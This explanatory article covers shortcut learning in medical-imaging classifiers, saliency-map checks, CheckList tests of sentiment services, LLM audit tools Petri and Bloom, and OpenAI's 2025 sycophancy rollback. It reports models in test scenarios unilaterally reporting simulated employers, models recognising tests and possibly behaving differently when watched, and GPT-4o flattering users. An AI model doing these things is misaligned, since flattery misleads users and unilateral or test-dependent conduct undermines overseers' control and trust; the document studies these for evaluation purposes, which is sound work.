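The researchers then trained another network to name the hospital instead of the disease. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and the token was one clue because its style varied between hospitals. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in image processing or file compression may have left traces throughout the picture.

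This proved that the images contained the information, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5% in every set, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC on Indiana |
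|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the disease was equally common at both training hospitals, knowing the hospital didn't help predict it, and the network did equally well on images from those hospitals and from Indiana. As the two disease rates moved apart, its score rose on images from the training hospitals and fell on those from Indiana. This is better evidence than the original comparison because hospitals differ in many ways, and here the researchers varied only one.

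A classifier trained and tested at a single hospital could still learn where an image was taken along with the disease. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency-department images without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

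### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that these groups had usually taken their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from another. Any systematic difference between the collections then predicts the label almost perfectly. They call the extreme form of this problem worst-case confounding.

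They rebuilt a typical network of this kind. Their first dataset combined 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic with 408 images from scientific publications and websites, 312 of which showed patients with COVID-19. Their second dataset, meant to be fairer, contained 96,270 images without COVID-19 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals in the same region.

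According to DeGrave and colleagues, networks trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish images. They describe this as losing half of the predictive performance, which is about right if measured from 0.5, the AUC for guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on images from their own dataset and 0.70 on the other, so taking all the images from one region had not removed the problem.

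A fall like this can also occur when the disease is easier to see in one set of images than in another. Images in scientific papers probably show the disease clearly, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive without visible signs in the lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted possible signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. It also remained with simpler models, which some earlier work had suggested might be less prone to shortcuts.

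They first looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the network's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted arrows drawn on the image, the left and right markers, the edges of the picture or the diaphragm.

Next they trained a generative adversarial network to make images without COVID-19 resemble images with it, and vice versa. In such a network, one part alters images and another is trained to distinguish the results from real ones. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often also had different markers and borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the changes included most of what the classifiers relied on. Because the network made all the changes at once, the test did not show how much the markers mattered by themselves.

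The researchers edited images by hand to test which features the network relied on. In one pair, they swapped the markers on the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. For the patient without COVID-19, the network's estimated probability of the disease rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had a larger effect in only 4 of 1,000 trials. For the patient with COVID-19, the estimate fell from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the marker affected the estimate but the network also relied on other features. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in COVID-19 images, raised the estimate from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%.

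These networks probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the published models had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it on patients or only for research.

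### Why the held-out test misses a shortcut

As with Lipton's orange basketballs, the held-out X-rays came from the same collections as the training images, so the shortcut worked on them too. Testing on more of these images would only have measured the inflated score more precisely.

There is a further difficulty, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on the held-out test. Take a model with two inputs. The first, s, is 1 if the lungs contain a shadow and 0 otherwise. The second, m, is 1 if the picture has a certain marker and 0 otherwise. The model's score is

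score = w₁s + w₂m

Suppose the marker appears in the available data exactly when the shadow does, so s and m are always equal. Then every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same scores, and no image in the collection can distinguish a model that uses only the shadow (weights of 1 and 0) from one that uses only the marker (weights of 0 and 1). At a new hospital, a patient with a shadow and no marker gets a score of 1 from the first model and 0 from the second.

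An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed for the starting weights, can determine which of these models training produces, because nothing in the data does. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks for vision, medical imaging, language and health records that differed only in such choices. In every application, the networks performed equally well on held-out tests but differently on tests of how they would behave in practical use. DeGrave described a similar problem to Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Research groups had published instructions for making their models instead of the models themselves, and the same instructions could produce a range of models. His team created and audited hundreds.

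Some shortcuts improve the held-out score, and D'Amour and colleagues contrast these with underspecification. In one example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on facts that were not in the picture, so the most accurate model had to use it. Identifying the hospital improved the score in the same way in Zech's mixed data. All well-trained versions of a model are likely to share a fault of this kind, so comparing versions trained with different seeds will not reveal it.

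### Tests that can reveal one

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that go beyond an overall score on held-out data: breaking results down by subgroup, testing on data that differs from the training data in a known way, and making matched changes to individual inputs. The X-ray studies used all three, and each kind of test has a weakness.

Scoring each hospital separately takes almost no work. Anyone with Zech's test images could have done it and found scores of 0.733 and 0.805, compared with 0.931 for the two hospitals combined. But this requires images with and without the disease from each source. In DeGrave's Spanish dataset, one collection contained only COVID-19 patients and the other contained none, so neither could be scored separately.

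Testing on outside data exposed the problem in both studies, but it can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front or back, at new hospitals as well as the original ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it and still score well there. They suspect that shortcuts like these account for part of the remaining 0.76. Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that could work almost anywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A network that detects tubes could score well but miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have not yet been treated.

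Altered images avoid this limitation because the tester changes one feature and leaves the disease unchanged. DeGrave and colleagues took the idea from behavioural tests of language software, which start from a list of abilities that a model should have. But the tester must first suspect that the network relies on the feature. An edit can also change the network's output simply because the image looks odd, so DeGrave and colleagues compared their edits with random ones.

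### How a saliency map works

A saliency map seems to show what a network is using, so it could lead a person to suspect that the network relies on signs of the hospital. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the network's score for an answer would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If the score were 3x₁ + x₂ for an image of two pixels, the gradient would be 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, and the map would show the first as more important. In a deep network, the gradient varies from image to image because different images activate different units.

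The gradient can miss an important pixel if the score has stopped rising. Suppose the score equals x up to a limit of 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score is 1 only because of this pixel. A method called integrated gradients starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and moves in small steps to the real one:

importance of a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × (average gradient along the way)

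With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives an importance of 1, which is the whole score. DeGrave and colleagues used an extension of this method that averages over many baselines, taken from training images without COVID-19.

### Two checks on saliency maps

A map can look convincing without depending on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network can do no better than guess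 on new images, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as did those of GradCAM, which measures gradients at a late layer and gives a coarser picture. Two other popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed. In the first test, their maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. A developer who saw the outline of a bird in such a map might conclude that the network was responding to the bird.

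Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers soon scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but the bird remained visible even after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. This is because the method multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, so the shape of a bright object shows through whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one.

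DeGrave's method belongs to this family, so the look of the maps alone would have been weak evidence. But the team had also hidden the 10% of pixels ranked most important in the maps for each of 100 images, and this affected the output more than hiding random pixels did. Together with the exchanged markers, that result gives good reason to accept their account. A method must pass the randomisation tests to be useful for debugging a network, but it may still mislead if it passes.

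### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues began with a strong suspicion because they knew how others had assembled the data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case where the person using the explanation does not know what to look for. They added artificial shortcuts to images and trained models that verifiably relied on them, so they knew what the explanations should reveal. They assessed three kinds of explanation: maps of important pixels, measures of how strongly a model responds to a concept people can name, and lists of the training examples that most influenced an answer.

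None of the methods was effective when the user did not already know the shortcut, and they did especially badly with shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Maps of important pixels also indicated shortcuts in models that had none. A developer who finds nothing suspicious in the maps therefore has little evidence that the model is free of shortcuts, and one who finds something suspicious still has to test it.

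*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of explanation reveal an unknown shortcut, and argues that some may be effective. But even if a model with a shortcut produces measurably different explanations from one without, a developer who has no shortcut-free version for comparison may not be able to use the difference.

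Janizek told the Allen School that a network may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many. His team therefore drew a random sample of 100 images from each dataset, rather than choosing a few striking examples, and recorded how often the maps highlighted a marker.

### Work since the pandemic

Later research has examined cues other than markers and arrows. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can exploit cues too subtle for people to notice. Age, sex and race have acted as unintended predictors of disease in chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and brain scans. A saliency map may highlight ordinary tissue, leaving the viewer unable to tell what the network detected there.

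A second disease may also serve as a shortcut. Many X-ray models learn to report several conditions at once, and *RoentMod* (2025) proposes that such a model may treat one condition as evidence of another because the two often occur together. To test this, its developers built a program that changes the findings in real chest X-rays, then observed how diagnostic models responded. The test extends DeGrave's exchange of markers to the medical content of the image, on a larger scale. The results indicate that leading multi-condition models may use shortcuts. Shortcuts also affect models that learn from images and text together, such as MedCLIP, the subject of *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026).

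Developers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each respond to a particular shortcut, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a model can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found that sharpness and contrast differed between the two groups in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This method can find only the shortcuts for which someone has built a detector. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a broader tool, which summarises a large collection and suggests which images a person should examine. The paper cites shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few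 models fit for clinical use.

Researchers are also trying to train models not to rely on shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods that aim to separate the features of a disease from other features, such as those of the scanner or hospital. DeGrave and colleagues explain why one popular approach, which makes a network insensitive to where an image came from, cannot work under worst-case confounding, where all the COVID-19 images come from one source and all the others from another. Removing every trace of the source would then also remove the difference between sick and healthy patients. According to Physics World, they recommend that every hospital in a study collect images both with and without the disease.

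## Commercial sentiment classifiers tested like software

DeGrave and colleagues were inspired by behavioural tests of language software, which check how a model responds to chosen inputs without looking inside it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) set out a general method for writing such tests, called CheckList, and tried it on the sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell. A sentiment classifier rates a text as positive, negative or neutral, and an airline might use one to sort the tweets it receives from passengers. Without access to the classifiers' weights or training data, the researchers sent sentences to the paid services and compared the answers with what they expected.

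### A grid of abilities and test types

CheckList begins with a grid in which each row is an ability that a model needs for its task and each column is one of three types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten abilities to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, tolerance of typing errors, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what a pronoun refers to, who did what to whom, and simple logic. The tester tries to fill as many cells as possible.

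A minimum functionality test gives the model simple inputs with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

For a minimum functionality test of negation, the tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each slot. With "didn't" and "can't say I" in the first slot, "love" and "like" in the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" in the third, a program produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all of them negative. The failure rate is the share the model gets wrong. On a much larger set of sentences from this template, Google's classifier had a failure rate of 76.4%. The CheckList software uses a language model to suggest words for a blank,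 so testers don't have to think of every word themselves. The tester keeps the suitable ones.

The researchers' example grid has no negation tests of the other two types, but they are easy to write. An invariance test could use the template "The {thing} wasn't {adjective}" and change "wasn't" to "was not". Five things and 20 adjectives give 100 pairs of sentences. If the classifier's answer changes in 7 of the pairs, the failure rate is 7%. Ribeiro and colleagues count a change only if the model's probability also moves by more than 0.1, to avoid reporting trivial changes as faults.

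For a directional test, the tester could add "I would not {verb} you" to the end of real tweets to an airline, with "recommend", "choose" and "trust" as the verbs. The added sentence is a complaint, so it should not make the tweet more positive. A hundred tweets give 300 pairs of original and extended tweets. If the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 in 60 pairs, the failure rate is 20%.

### Tests without labelled answers

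Neither that last test nor the invariance test needs labelled tweets, because the tester only compares two outputs of the same model. In the last test, adding a complaint should not make the model rate a tweet as more positive, whether the tweet was angry or delighted to begin with.

Invariance and directional tests both come from the metamorphic testing of ordinary software. For instance, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 to ten decimal places can still check that a sine program gives the same result for 1.3 and π − 1.3, since sin(x) = sin(π − x). But a program that returns zero for every input also passes. Similarly, a classifier that labels everything neutral would pass every invariance test, and every directional test that only forbids a change in the wrong direction. Minimum functionality tests would expose such a classifier.

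Some relations have no exceptions, unlike the paraphrase relation that caused Terragni's false alarms. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. If question A duplicates question B, B also duplicates A. But when the researchers swapped the order of the questions, BERT changed its answer for 4.4% of pairs and RoBERTa for 2.2%. Each change is certainly a fault, although the test doesn't show which of the two answers was wrong.

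### What the commercial classifiers got wrong

The table gives failure rates for some of the sentiment tests. The last column is for RoBERTa, which had learned sentiment from film reviews.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative adjectives | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Add a negative phrase, such as "You are lame" | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
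| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 7.4% |
| Negated negative: "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| Past opinion against present opinion | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 11.0% |
| Negation at the end: "…would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 7.2% |
| Negated positive with neutral words in between | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.2% |

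Google's classifier scored more than a third of the tweets noticeably more positively after the researchers added an insult. All three commercial systems failed almost completely when the negation came at the end of the sentence or far from the word it applied to. The researchers ran these tests in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020.

They were surprised that the research models did better on almost every test, since the companies list social media among the uses of their products and use customer feedback to correct them. The exceptions were tests where the right answer was "neutral", which the research models were unlikely to pass because they had been trained only on positive and negative examples.

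BERT and RoBERTa also show why a held-out test can miss this kind of fault. About 18% of the film reviews in the held-out set contained a negation, and the two models classified 91.5% and 93.9% of those correctly. Yet BERT failed 84.8% of the template sentences with a negation at the end. A real review that contains "not" usually has other words that indicate its tone, so a model can probably classify it correctly while ignoring the negation, but the template sentences leave those words out.

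A failure rate of 100% means that the classifier cannot handle the sentence pattern being tested, but it doesn't measure how many real tweets contain that pattern. Sentences from one template also tend to fail together, like Kaur's families of similar prompts, so hundreds of them count as far fewer independent tests.

### Testers with and without the method

Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the classifiers. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own test sets, including one for negation, and had repeatedly fixed faults that customers reported. During the session, the team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. The researchers report that these exposed many faults the team hadn't known about, but they give no count. Some of the team's ideas for tests were new to the researchers, such as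 hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation, as in "I wish it was good".

A more controlled study had 18 participants, 8 from industry and 10 from universities, all with some training in language processing. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test how well BERT detects duplicate questions. They were split into three groups of six. The first had no guidance, the second had the list of abilities with short descriptions, and the third had both the list and the template software. The researchers asked everyone to write only minimum functionality tests. The table gives averages per person.

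| Group | Tests written | Examples per test | Abilities covered | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198.0 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

A test counts as a bug here if the participant considered its failures at least worth investigating and fixing. Someone who had written none of the tests rated them again, and the overall results were nearly identical.

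Most of the improvement came from the list of abilities. Adding the templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40, but participants found less than one extra bug each, a difference that could be due to chance with only six people in a group. The gain from the list was much larger, though the comparison favours it somewhat because Ribeiro and colleagues had themselves found failures in the abilities they listed. A list from someone who knew less about such models might have helped less.

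CheckList therefore still depends on a person's intuition, but at an earlier point. The tester decides which abilities matter, rather than judging whether outputs seem right, and an ability that nobody lists gets no test. Similarly, OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released an update in 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Ribeiro and colleagues say that their ten abilities are only a starting point, and the Microsoft team added others, such as handling both single sentences and whole paragraphs.

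Even a listed ability is tested only in the ways that someone thought of. All three commercial classifiers correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, whereas BERT rated them as negative for some groups of people and positive for others. The researchers conclude only that any unfairness in the commercial systems is not severe enough to make them fail such simple tests.

### How far developers use such tests

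Researchers were enthusiastic about CheckList, and Ribeiro and colleagues won the award for best overall paper at ACL 2020, a leading conference on language processing. Developers seem to have adopted this kind of testing much less.

In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues examined the test code of 398 open-source projects and surveyed 100 practitioners. They chose projects that train their own models and excluded inactive and toy ones. Developers mostly relied on smoke tests, which check that a program runs without crashing, and on simple rules that the data or outputs must obey. They usually wrote these checks themselves with general-purpose programming libraries. Metamorphic tests were rare. The practitioners said that specialised tools took too much effort to integrate and did not fit well with how they worked.

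Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in an earlier and closer study of 11 open-source projects, *Studying the Practices of Testing Machine Learning Software in the Wild*. They read the test files by hand and sorted the tests into 15 strategies. Plain assertions about a program's values and checks on its error handling together made up about half. Developers often tested whether results were correct and consistent, but they seldom tested for bias, which accounted for 6% of the properties tested in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision.

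Both studies looked at public code, so they would not have included the Microsoft team's in-house test sets, and a company that sells a model has more reason to test it. But that team had also missed faults that a few hours of work with a list revealed, so the gap is probably not limited to open-source projects.

### Tests that a language model writes, runs and scores

Templates suit a classifier that gives one of three answers, but they are much less useful for a chatbot, whose replies may run to pages and whose faults may appear only after several turns of conversation. Since 2025, some researchers have had other language models do the testing.

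Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name that tests one language model using two others. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to test. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the tester plays someone at the start of a manic episode to see whether the model will support their destructive plans. A model called the auditor turns the instruction into a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the user's messages, invents the results of any software tools the target uses, and can return to an earlier point to try another approach. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user.

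Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, and some of the models tried to report their simulated employers for wrongdoing. It then made matched changes to the scenario, much as a CheckList user would. In one version, the company was secretly dumping clean water into the ocean, and the documents stated that this was harmless. The models reported the company less often than when the wrongdoing was real, but some still did. Anthropic suspects they were partly responding to the story's structure.

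Petri explores a wide range of behaviour. Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

- Understanding: a language model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, with any examples, and writes a fuller account of what to look for.
- Ideation: it invents situations that might bring the behaviour out.
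- Rollout: it plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the target for each situation.
- Judgment: a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. It serves the same purpose as CheckList's failure rate, but uses invented situations instead of filled-in templates and a judge's score instead of a known answer. Gupta and colleagues took a few days to devise and generate tests of four behaviours, including sabotage and encouraging a user's delusions, and then ran them on 16 models. Bloom gives testers less control than templates do. It writes new conversations on each run and cannot guarantee that two of them differ by exactly one word, so it is poorly suited to invariance tests.

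### How well an automated judge agrees with people

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several language models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A Spearman correlation is 1 if the judge and the person rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

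A correlation of 0.86 is good, but with only 40 transcripts, the true figure could lie anywhere between about 0.75 and 0.92 by the usual approximation. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that these same Claude models made, which probably helped the models. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee similar rates, because a judge that gave every transcript two points more than a person did would correlate perfectly but put many more conversations over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed best on the low and high ones. In a separate check, Bloom clearly distinguished nine of ten models with planted faults from the same models without them.

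Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose the behaviour occurs in a proportion p of conversations, and the judge flags a proportion s of those and a proportion f of the rest. Then

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

With p = 1%, s = 90% and f = 2%, the measured rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. That is nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged conversations are false alarms. If the behaviour occurred half the time, the rate measured by the same judge would be 46%, which is close enough for most purposes.

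A judge's mistakes affect comparisons between models less if it makes the same mistakes about all of them, but it may not. Anthropic had five models judge the same Petri transcripts and found that GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as better behaved than the other judges did, while mostly agreeing with them about the rest. Anthropic calls the evidence for such bias slight. Another judge, o4-mini, tended to give scores of either 1 or 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85.

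Some judges also marked a conversation as misaligned (Anthropic's term for a wide range of worrying conduct) despite explicit instructions not to, apparently because it contained something else worth pointing out. Adding extra categories such as "disappointing behavior" reduced this. Judges also invented details of transcripts, but less often when they had to quote the relevant passages before summing up. Anthropic advises users to read a sample of transcripts themselves. Gupta and colleagues warn against using Bloom for matters of fact, such as whether a difficult proof is right, because the judge may not be able to tell.

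The model that plays the user also affects the result. One of Bloom's planted faults was enthusiasm that grew during a conversation. The faulty model scored only about one point higher than the normal one when GPT-5 was the tester, but about six points higher with other testers. An elicitation rate therefore depends on the tester and judge as well as the target, and Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the full settings with any figure.

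### When the model recognises a test

Unlike a sentiment classifier, a recent language model might behave better because someone is testing it. Several features of the messages from Petri's auditor revealed that they were part of a test. For example, they used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users do and contained almost six times as many questions.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies: an additional model that checks each of the auditor's moves and has it rewritten if it seems implausible, and revised seed instructions with more background detail. Together they reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much they reduced suspicions that the models didn't voice. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative in the revised scenarios. After reading the transcripts,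 Anthropic thought this was probably because the temptations had become harder to notice, rather than because the models' behaviour had improved.

Awareness of a test may not always make a model look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models' ranking carried over to real use better than their rates did, since models that scored well on the test also tended to do well in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, is more doubtful, telling NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

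The third version of Petri has an add-on meant to close this gap by running the target with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. Anthropic has passed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so that users will see its results as independent of any AI company. IT Brief New Zealand reported the change in May 2026. Bloom, now part of Petri, writes both the seed instructions and the scoring categories from a plain description of a behaviour, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*. A person still has to supply the description, and Anthropic found in 2025 that language models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions from scratch.

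## Two unintended habits of ChatGPT: flattery and goblins

ChatGPT has twice picked up a habit that nobody at OpenAI was testing for. In April 2025 an update caused it to flatter its users, and from late 2025 it mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI published an account of each episode, but outsiders cannot check most of the details.

### Four checks before the April 2025 update

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree at the expense of honest judgement.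 OpenAI had put this part of the intended behaviour in writing in its Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

In a longer statement of 2 May, OpenAI describes four kinds of check that an update goes through before launch.

| Check | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
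| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| A/B tests | A small number of users try the new model, and OpenAI compares ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

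The three favourable results gave little information about flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch tested for sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly covered deliberate misuse of the model, whereas flattery affects people with no bad intentions.

The A/B tests had a different weakness. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and the A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of rating. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, the flattery would also have improved its A/B results. The held-out X-rays failed to expose a shortcut for a similar reason.

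People tend to like flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in *Science* by Cheng and others, which compared 11 models with human advisers and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the human advisers did. Participants who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel, yet they preferred and trusted the validating assistants more, so those assistants would do well in an A/B test that measures preference.

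The remaining check was the vibe checks, in which model designers who know the Model Spec well look for problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no tester explicitly reported it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

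OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new version. By Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old model brought back more balanced replies, which suggests the fault was in the updated model, not in the software that serves it.

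### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small adjustments separately, combining them, and evaluating the result. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

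An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.12 to the flattering reply's score. With either change alone, the frank reply still leads by 0.08. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.04, and training makes flattery more likely. Someone who tested each change separately would see the frank reply's lead shrink but would not see the flattering reply win.

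Testing changes one at a time therefore does not show that several individually harmless changes will be harmless together. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, but none of its measurements would have shown the margin shrinking.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Rolling back the update removed all the changes at once, so it could not show which of them mattered. Training a model with each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes would separate their effects, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. It says that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

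### When an expert's impression should stop a launch

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its testers, who were right about this update. But how much weight their next warning deserves also depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI does not say.

Suppose a share b of updates have a serious fault in behaviour. Testers sense something wrong in a share s of the faulty updates and in a share f of the sound ones. The probability that an update is faulty, given a warning, is

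P = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

If one update in ten is faulty (b = 0.1) and testers notice 80% of the faulty ones (s = 0.8), an update they flag has a 64% chance of being faulty when the false-alarm rate f is 5%, but only a 23% chance when f is 30%. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with either false-alarm rate.

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, too few to estimate the testers' false-alarm rate precisely. Even if four of the updates had been harmless and testers had objected to none of them, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be 53%.

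The decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Holding back an update is worthwhile on average if a faulty launch does more than (1 − P)/P times as much harm as a needless delay, or about 3.4 times when P is 23%. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom ask it for personal advice, a faulty launch probably does that much more harm than a few days' delay, so waiting is probably worthwhile even if the testers are often wrong.

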